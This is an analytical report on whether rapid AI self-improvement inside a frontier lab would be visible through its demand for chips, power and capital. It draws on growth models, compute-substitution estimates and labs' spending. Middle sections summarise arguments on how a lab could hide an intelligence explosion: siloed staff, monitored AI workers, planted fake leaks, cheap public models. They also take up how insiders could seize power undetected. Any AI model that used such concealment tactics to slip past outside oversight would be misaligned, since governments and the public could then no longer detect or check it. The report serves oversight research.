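# Whether rapid self-improvement inside an AI lab would show in its demand for chips, power and money

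## The question and who could notice

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. They train and run these models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and they now use the models to help with research on the next generation. If the models became helpful enough, labs might make years of progress in months. Governments, rivals and the public would want to know if this had begun, but almost none of them can look inside a lab. Some outsiders can see the chips, electricity, rented machines and money that a lab uses.

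A lab whose research was speeding up might need far more chips, power and money, which would give its suppliers some warning. It might instead speed up using machines it already had, and its suppliers would notice little. To tell which was happening, an outsider would first need to know how the supply works.

### How a lab gets its compute

Compute is computing power for AI, measured in chips, operations performed, or the money spent on them. It reaches a lab through several firms. Nvidia designs most of the chips, though Google and Amazon also design their own. Another company, usually TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures the chips and packages them, joining the processor to its memory in one unit. Both steps still happen largely in Taiwan, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of a possible US national project to build superintelligent AI.

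The finished chips go into data centers. Some labs own their data centers, while others rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which buy the chips and sell the use of them under contracts that can run for years. Several labs do both. A large data center can draw as much electricity as a city, so someone has to arrange a grid connection or build a power plant next door. For labs without a rich parent company, customers' fees have not covered the costs, so investors and lenders make up the difference. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that frontier companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined.

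A lab divides the compute it has among training new models, experiments and inference. Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas before anyone commits to a full training run. Inference is the running of trained models, either for customers (external) or for the lab's own work (internal). Reallocation is moving compute from one of these uses to another without buying more. Suppliers are badly placed to see it, since the chips and the building stay the same and the electricity bill may hardly change.

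| Outsider | What they might notice | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Larger or more urgent orders | Future deliveries |
| Cloud providers | More rented capacity, or a different pattern of use on it | New capacity, and the machines the lab already rents |
| Utilities and grid operators | Requests for connections, higher load | New connections and, in principle, current supply |
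| Investors and lenders | Bigger or earlier requests for cash | The next investment or loan |
| Officials | Permit applications, reports the law requires, intelligence | Permits, export licences and, with legal authority, permission to carry on |

Most of these powers can only limit a lab's growth. If a chip maker stops deliveries or an investor declines the next funding round, the lab can keep running the machines it already has. Cloud providers can do more, because they can shut off the machines a lab rents from them. Utilities and governments can also halt existing operations, although a utility would ordinarily need legal or contractual grounds to cut off a paying customer. A lab that owns its data centers does not depend on a cloud provider. An acceleration that needed no new purchases would therefore leave most outsiders without warning or leverage.

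Foreign governments also belong in the last row. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an AI Frontiers article, argues that states have strong reason to watch how far their rivals have got, and that those which detect significant progress toward superintelligence will try to sabotage it.

### What would be speeding up

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Partial automation has already begun. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures on how much of the company's research and development its models carried out while people supervised them only at a high level. The share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

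Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It could run through hardware, software or both. A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and methods, without more or better chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this kind partly because its feedback is fast. A lab can put an improved model back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. This makes a software-driven explosion harder for outsiders to notice, because purchase orders and building sites come from the slow hardware steps.

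Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders have access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term more narrowly, for systems that only the developer can use. Its example is GPT-4, which OpenAI had available in-house for six months before releasing it. METR, which evaluates what frontier models can do, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a test just before release does nothing about risks from a model that staff have been using for months. It also says that a lab working in secret exposes the public to those risks without the public knowing.

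The last term is independence, the point at which no outside supplier, investor or official could still stop the lab by withholding something. Taken literally, this standard is hard to meet, because every lab needs electricity and sits in some country's territory. But a lab that depends on all its suppliers over five years could need hardly any of them over the next six months, and if the explosion took six months, only the shorter period would matter.

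### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good described the process decades before any machine could take part in it. Good (1962) imagined researchers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to build one with that of a baby. For a small percentage more, they could build a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was put together, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good's account places the large expense before the intelligence explosion. The successor could then reduce spending because it is more economical, or increase it because it is larger.

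Irving John Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", contains the best-known version of the self-improvement argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (the passage appears in organism.earth's collection of his quotes). Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

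*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about, among other things, how much a self-improving firm would depend on outside suppliers. Yudkowsky granted that a firm improving its own software still has to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and that it cannot improve what happens outside its walls. He argued that its gains compound more as it takes over more of its supply chain. The clearest case he could imagine was molecular nanotechnology, manufacturing at the scale of atoms, which could absorb most of its own supply chain. He also expected fast gains in AI partly because he thought the world already had more hardware capability than anyone understood how to use. Hanson replied that futurists habitually imagine more self-sufficiency than real economies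 allow. He argued that advances in each place depend on advances everywhere else, and that small isolated groups grow more capable but stay far behind groups that trade.

Later events give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The leading labs buy their chips through a supply chain as complex as Hanson would have predicted. They also hold very large stocks of hardware, and better software might do much more with it, as Yudkowsky argued.

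Nick Bostrom asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* whether national or international authorities would see an explosion coming. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes the passage at length. Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard, but would probably start once prestigious scientists took imminent superintelligence seriously. A government could then promptly nationalize any project that showed enough progress. Tracking only the leader might just require watching the few best-resourced projects. Bostrom expected AI research to be harder to monitor than projects that need a lot of physical capital, because he thought it needed only a personal computer. Frontier AI now needs enormous physical capital, so by his own reasoning it should be easier to watch than he expected. Carrigan finds the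 passage politically naive, not least because it assumes that technology firms are not already part of the national security apparatus.

Some of Bostrom's readers were less sure that gains inside a project would show outside it. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group, one participant compared a superintelligence to a large island with a lot of internal trade that doesn't show up in the outside economy. Someone who becomes ten thousand times better at building houses, but builds only one for personal use, adds nothing to the local economy's figures. Another participant, Paul Christiano, thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's. If Christiano is right, a lab has a motive to keep its gains internal.

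### Could a lab keep it hidden?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly sets out the objections to the idea that a lab could hide an acceleration, although its author ends up resisting them. The computing and energy requirements would be hard to hide. The post illustrates their size with a satellite image of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, marked with a rectangle the size of a football field for scale. Labs have to raise capital continually, which is much easier for a company building in public. A large workforce would know, and somebody is more likely to leak bigger news. Training powerful models might require interactions with customers, which would force the lab to release something close to its best. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway.

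The author argues that the buildings may not reveal the explosion, because most of the construction would happen before it began and a data center serving weak models to consumers looks very similar to one running powerful agents for the lab itself. If the explosion lasted only a few months, few physical changes would be needed during that time. As for leaks, the author expects that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. These workers cannot leave the workplace, and the company can store, monitor and erase everything they produce. The remaining human staff could work in silos, under AI surveillance.

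The author is less confident about fundraising. He or she estimates that an explosion could cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, and suggests that a lab could keep charging for less capable models or give limited access to firms in fields like quantitative finance. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 shows that investors will put large sums into an AI lab, but it is weak evidence of what they would give a lab that showed them nothing new, because OpenAI had the fastest-growing app on record.

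The author also concedes that someone could expose the secret by adding up a lab's inference compute and finding far more than its models on sale would need. This is hard to do from outside, because it requires knowing how much compute each model takes to run and how heavily customers use it. A lab ahead of its rivals could also serve small, cheap, competitive models to the public and keep most of its inference compute for research. Overall, the author considers a secret explosion somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning.

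The first commenter under the post doubted the premise of a sudden jump. If such gains were possible, the largest firms would get them, and investors expecting less competition would already value those firms far more highly. Other countries could also tell which companies to police, since there would be only one or two candidates. The commenter added that the evidence so far counts against secrecy. The author answered that progress could be smooth inside a company but look abrupt from outside, because a lab that keeps to its usual release schedule while its research speeds up will improve more with each release. Observers could notice these larger improvements without any data on chips, provided the lab still releases its best models, which the author doubts. Another comment was that a lab could spread fake leaks until nobody believed a real one. A further suggestion was that a whistleblower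 would need proof, such as logs, model outputs or a good amount of internal correspondence, and the author became somewhat more hopeful that whistleblowers could make a credible case.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the question of whether a lab has the chips is separated from the question of how it uses them. An enormous number of chips is very hard to hide, but knowing that a lab has them reveals almost nothing about what they are doing at any given time. A lab could publish photographs of its data centers and still conceal that half the work inside had moved from customers to research. The argument that a lab could keep rapid self-improvement secret is weak because it assumes that the existing chips would be enough. If faster research soon required more, the lab would have to buy again, in a larger order than before.

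Stix and colleagues adopt that assumption, citing other researchers for it, and draw a political conclusion. Outsiders have so far relied on hardware as a signal. An explosion that came almost entirely from software would not need significant additional hardware, so a company, or a small group inside one, could accumulate power that would be "virtually impossible to detect from the outside" until its systems were very advanced. Little would check that power, because regulators work at human speed and employees lose their bargaining position when the company can do without them. At the extreme, a few executives and trusted researchers with privileged access could use the system against an elected government, with far fewer accomplices than past coups needed.

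Their worked example is less extreme than this. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, suppose that AI assistance raises this to nine times, and find that a year's progress then takes six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold gain each year and would cut the time to four months. Either rate leaves outsiders some time to react, if they find out. To help ensure that they do, Stix and colleagues suggest that labs tell the government about their internal systems in exchange for access to energy and better security.

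### The order of work for an outside observer

Before looking at any evidence, it makes sense to estimate how much more compute a lab would need if its research sped up, and how much of that it could find by reallocation. Only the remainder would require new orders. The observer can then look at where this extra demand might show, starting with the chip makers and cloud providers, who are closest to the machines, and consider whether each would pass on what it saw. Power use and construction come next, then investors' information and company filings, then whatever the law obliges labs to report.

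Labs are already expanding quickly, so any sign that emerges still has to stand out from ordinary growth. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the sign is if the lab is accelerating than if it is not. If a doubling of chip orders is equally likely either way, its ratio is one and the observer learns nothing from it. Cases where the facts inside a lab later became public can show how well such inferences work. The last question is timing, since even a correct inference is of little use if it arrives after the lab has reached independence.

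## Working out whether faster research needs more computing power

AI researchers usually need chips to find out whether their ideas work. If AI systems take over the research, a lab will have far more ideas to test, but a supplier will notice only if testing them takes far more chips. Economists have modelled this in several ways, and the simplest models leave out compute.

### Growth from labor alone

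Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists often apply to research. Let A be the quality of a lab's software, such as how much capability the lab gets from a given amount of compute, and let E be the research labor working to improve it. Then:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. Lambda (λ) measures how much extra progress comes from extra labor. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Beta (β) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

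While the researchers are human, E grows only as fast as the lab can hire. Full automation changes this. If software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and research accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Chan and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β. This r is the returns to research effort, or how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

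In their worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They put the first doubling at 4.5 months, because software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about that often. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, and nine doublings take about 17 months. By then the lab would make a year's worth of progress at today's rate in about five weeks. The calculation holds compute fixed, so the lab would reach this rate without buying any chips.

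The value of λ is surprisingly high. Economists usually cap it at 1, on the grounds that two researchers working at the same time should not achieve more than twice as much as one. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r changes the result little, to about 23 months. The uncertainty about r matters more. Chan and colleagues took their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two include values below 1, so in those fields the data are compatible with progress that fades out.

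Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true value of r might differ from these estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured labor by counting the names on published papers, a crude proxy. Their data also come from years in which compute was growing very fast, and some gains they credit to better ideas may have depended on bigger machines. The transformer, for example, the design behind current language models, improves results a lot at large scale and relatively little at small scale. If compute stopped growing, r would probably be lower than estimated. On the other hand, most estimates omit improvements made after the main training run, and they treat a brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones.

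### Adding compute

To see whether a lab could manage without new chips, research effort has to be split into labor (L) and experiment compute (K). The usual way to combine them is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

E = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits how fast research can go, however much labor the lab adds. The halves in the formula give both inputs equal weight, which is a simplification.

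Suppose that labor, compute and the pace of research all start at 1, and that AI systems then raise labor a hundredfold. Taking λ as 1, the formula gives these results:

| σ | Pace with 100 times the labor and the same compute | Highest pace possible on the same compute | Experiment compute needed for 10 times the pace, with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | No limit | No more than before |
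| 1 | 10 | No limit | No more than before |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 | 2.1 times as much |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 3.1 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 5.3 times as much |

If σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in labor makes the lab's research thirty times as fast with no added experiment compute. If σ is 0.71, the same increase makes research only about four times as fast, and the lab would also need to triple its experiment compute to reach ten times the original pace. With experiment compute fixed, the first tenfold increase in labor raises the pace to 2.4 times the original, the second raises it to 3.9 times, and no further increase could raise it past 5.7 times.

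Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this affects the condition for an explosion on fixed compute. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, progress can explode only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

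In the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1, labor's share of research multiplied by r has to exceed 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models goes on researchers' salaries. If that is labor's share, r would have to be above 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are well below that. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson nevertheless judges that returns are comfortably high enough when σ is 1.

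### What the labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what labs had bought. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a lab that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per researcher. If it uses a lot more, compute and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other.

Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and the price of compute from chip rental rates. They had almost no data on research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

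When they measured compute in raw operations, they estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. When they measured it by the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run, the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

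The estimates differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If research progress depends on the number of operations, labs were spending a larger share on an input as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace labor. If progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, they were spending a larger share on an input as it got more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

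Whether faster research needs more computing power depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and its largest training run also uses 100 units. If a useful experiment has to be 1% of the size of that run, the lab can run 100 of them. Once the largest run grows to 1,000 units, each experiment uses 10, and the same research compute is enough for only 10 experiments. But if experiments of the old size still show what will work in the larger model, the lab can keep running 100. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may not reveal much about very large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and they might learn to do it better with more research.

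Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu say the higher estimate rests on relatively better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed the result, which they say should not have happened if raw operations were the right measure. The lower estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitutability inconclusive.

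### Objections to the bottleneck

The Forethought note came out a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, in response to an argument from Epoch AI. Epoch had taken a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing plants. With equal weights, that value limits AI research to about six times its present pace, however many researchers the lab adds. Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the limit between roughly 2 and 100 times the present pace.

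Forethought replies, in part, that factories are a poor guide. The economic studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also count only additional workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. Firms can also reorganise around whatever is abundant. This takes human organisations years, but fast AI workers might do it in days or weeks.

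Forethought also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. A ceiling of six means that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make AI software improve even ten times as fast as it does now. Such researchers could presumably design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every part of the code. A skeptic can still accept the low ceiling, and Forethought concedes that this position is worth exploring.

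The most important objection for chip demand is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second model excludes this benefit, because an efficiency gain improves the frontier training run by the same proportion, so the ratio between experiments and the frontier run doesn't change. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed down, even though near-frontier experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

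This is good evidence that research does not strictly depend on near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence that a lab could stop buying chips, because labs had far more compute at the end of that decade than at the beginning. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute, and capability then stagnates. A lab in that position could discover a great deal on its existing chips and only later need a much larger cluster, to train models that benefit from those discoveries.

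Forethought's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1, in the wide gap between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Across this range, compute limits research speed by similar amounts at first, but the difference grows as labor increases. With 100 times the labor, research is 6 times as fast at the lower end and 10 times as fast at the upper end. With 100,000 times the labor, the figures are 20 and 316. The note gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of at least 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. Software might also be far from its limits. Forethought's simulation of the explosion's size assumed that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation.

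### Measuring the feedback directly

Modellers still disagree about how compute contributes to research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill wrote with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, uses the same growth equation as Chan and colleagues, but its E stands for experiment compute alone. They chose this because it is plausible and keeps the model simple. If they are right, AI researchers cannot speed up research until the lab gives them more compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), compute matters because it runs AI researchers. The paper leaves the role of experiments for future work, although it acknowledges that they could be a bottleneck. The two models make opposite predictions about a lab's orders for compute, almost entirely because of what their builders chose to include.

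Cunningham and colleagues try to get around the problem by measuring how strong the whole feedback loop is. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or compute. The condition is that three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year;
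- the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5, using a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks;
- the response of research effort to capability, for which they have almost no evidence.

The unknown number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025. If the productivity gain was spread evenly over those points, it was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower, though they also think it has been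 rising.

Compute still affects this calculation, because gains in AI capability might speed up research less once AI researchers are all waiting for chips. The acceleration would then be real but temporary. It could also end for reasons that have little to do with chips. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI systems make one almost free. The lab's efficiency would nearly double, then stop improving until someone made the other stage cheaper.

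In METR (2026), a note, two of the paper's authors say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Much of the information they would need is inside the labs, and there are no public data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Honest answers would probably be better evidence about σ than the existing estimates.

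Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, look at what happens when AI also speeds up the rest of the economy. Better AI brings in money, the money buys compute, and the compute makes better AI. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the model uses a matrix to record how much each stock, such as software or compute, speeds up its own growth and that of the others. Growth accelerates if the combined feedback, measured by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, is above 1. Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately can therefore do so together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software's effect on its own growth is 0.8 and compute's is 0.7, so neither would accelerate alone. If each also affects the other's growth with a strength of 0.3, the combined figure is about 1.05, and growth accelerates.

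This kind of acceleration would be easier to see from outside, since it depends on the lab earning or raising money and spending it on compute. It would also be slower, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave these larger loops out of their calibration.

### How long training takes

Some research takes time no matter how many chips a lab owns. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can last three months or more. In their 17-month example, software doubles in less than three months by the third doubling and in about two weeks by the ninth, so a lab could not train a new model from scratch for each doubling. It could keep improving the same model after its main training run and make its models cheaper to run, but nobody knows how much progress those methods would allow.

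Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay such an explosion. Without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving training time as well takes one more doubling, which lets a lab train an equally capable model on half the compute. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. If automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days, an explosion that would have lasted 5 months lasts about 16 in the note's simple simulation. With 30-day runs, it lasts about 10. The note concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or improvements that need no retraining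 turn out to be large.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the limit more generally. If Chan and colleagues' doubling times kept shrinking at the same rate, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Ord proves that growth of this kind requires the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, to fall rapidly towards zero. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds only a finite amount.

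A fixed training time rules out the most extreme mathematical result, but growth can still be extremely fast. In one of Ord's examples, each round adds the square of the current level, so a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If each round took three months, the four rounds would take a year.

Efficiency gains have historically reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, and Forethought argues in another report that labs could use further gains to keep shortening them. A lab could also finish a training run sooner by spreading it over more chips, as far as the work can be divided. If it did not have those chips, it would have to order them, which means that long training runs could create demand for chips.

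The difficulty of dividing up research could instead reduce a lab's demand for chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as much, whereas two research teams that make the same discovery have mostly wasted one team's work. If this difficulty is what holds a lab back, extra chips would not help it much.

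### What each case predicts

Suppose a lab has a hundred times its original research labor and is deciding how to use extra compute. If σ is 2, doubling its experiment compute makes research about 8% faster, while doubling its labor again makes it nearly 90% faster, so the lab would use most of the compute to run more AI researchers. It might still want new chips, but it could accelerate a great deal without them, because better software also increases the number of researchers it can run. Suppliers would then see little new demand beyond what the lab's ordinary growth would explain.

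If σ is 0.71, the figures are almost reversed. Doubling experiment compute makes research about 80% faster, while doubling labor adds only 9%. With only ten times the original labor, doubling experiment compute already makes research about 60% faster, compared with 20% from doubling labor. A lab whose research was speeding up would therefore run short of experiment compute early, probably while people were still doing part of the work. It could take compute from its other uses for a time, but then it would have to order more.

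Forethought's range of 0.83 to 1 lies between these cases. The lab could make its research several times as fast without adding compute. At the lower end of the range, reaching ten times the pace would take about twice its original experiment compute, which is not a large purchase for a lab that is already expanding quickly.

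## Estimating how far a lab could go with the computing power it already has

A lab that needs more compute for experiments may already have some slack, meaning compute it can use for research without a new purchase. It can move machines from serving customers to running experiments, serve customers with less compute, or wait for capacity it ordered years ago.

### How many AI researchers the machines could run

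Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run once its models reached expert level. They start from OpenAI, which they think has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To put a figure on a day's research, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Then:

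10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million, while frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a roughly tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level models will cost no more to run than today's models, but there are reasons to doubt this. The benchmark figure counts the tokens that models used, whether or not they finished an expert's day of work. Actual use also looks more expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI agents a day at list prices. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, $600 buys 30 million tokens, or 60 researcher-days by Chan and colleagues' measure, yet OpenAI counted only about three days of agent work for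 each day of human work. The real discrepancy is likely to be smaller, because part of the bill is probably for text that the models read rather than wrote, which the benchmark figure leaves out.

An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* allows a rough check on Chan and colleagues' range. It says that all the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to another Epoch AI estimate. If it kept a tenth of the world's AI compute, it could run 3 to 17 million agents around the clock, or 10 to 51 million eight-hour days of work every day. This overlaps with Chan and colleagues' range, but it assumes more machines than exist now.

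The assumption could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If expert-level models needed a hundred times as much computing power to run as today's, the lab could still run 20,000 AI researchers at the low end of the range, 2 million. That is more than its human research staff.

However, a workforce of 20 million AI researchers would use all of the inference compute and leave none for customers. Most of that labor would also be wasted if experiments are the constraint. For a lab with 2,000 human researchers, 20 million is a ten-thousandfold increase in labor. With experiment compute fixed, the formula for combining labor and compute implies that research would be 100 times as fast if σ is 1, about 15 times as fast if σ is 0.83, and only 5.3 times as fast if σ is 0.71. In the last case, research would still be 3.9 times as fast with 1% as many AI researchers, or 200,000. Such a lab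 would need to find more compute for experiments, since it already has far more potential labor than it can use.

### How labs divide their compute

How much extra computing power a lab can find for research depends on how much its customers are using. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on cloud compute that year was $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so serving customers probably accounted for about a quarter of the total.

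In a newer breakdown, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60% to 40%. Both numbers come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. Epoch AI worked out the inference figure indirectly, from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%.

Figures for total compute spending are much better for 2026, but they don't show how much went to serving customers and how much to other work. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The research firm Sacra points out that this item includes spending beyond serving customer requests, so it can't be used to work out the cost of serving customers.

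An outsider can still narrow the range a little. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent 60 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in 2025. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) puts revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion. At the 2025 rate, serving customers would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the entire compute bill, so the cost per dollar must have fallen. If it fell to 40 cents, serving customers took about two thirds of the compute, and if it fell to 20 cents, about one third. Both are plausible, and they imply very different amounts of slack.

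Labs know how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic included compute allocation among the measures it chose to publish in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that governments collect such figures in confidence.

### Taking compute from customers

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. If it moved half of the customers' share to research, research would have 70 units, 1.75 times the original amount, without the lab buying any more compute. If it stopped serving customers entirely, research would have all 100 units, 2.5 times the original amount.

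To reach ten times the pace with a hundred times the labor, the lab needs 2.1 times its original experiment compute if σ is 0.83, and 3.1 times if σ is 0.71. Moving half of the customers' share of compute to experiments isn't enough in either case. Moving all of it is enough if σ is 0.83, but not if σ is 0.71.

The lab can free a little more computing power for experiments by postponing its next big model. If its 40 units of research compute are split as OpenAI's was in 2024, 36 go to experiments and similar work and 4 to final training runs. Adding 30 units from customers and the 4 from training gives experiments 70 units, 1.94 times as much as before.

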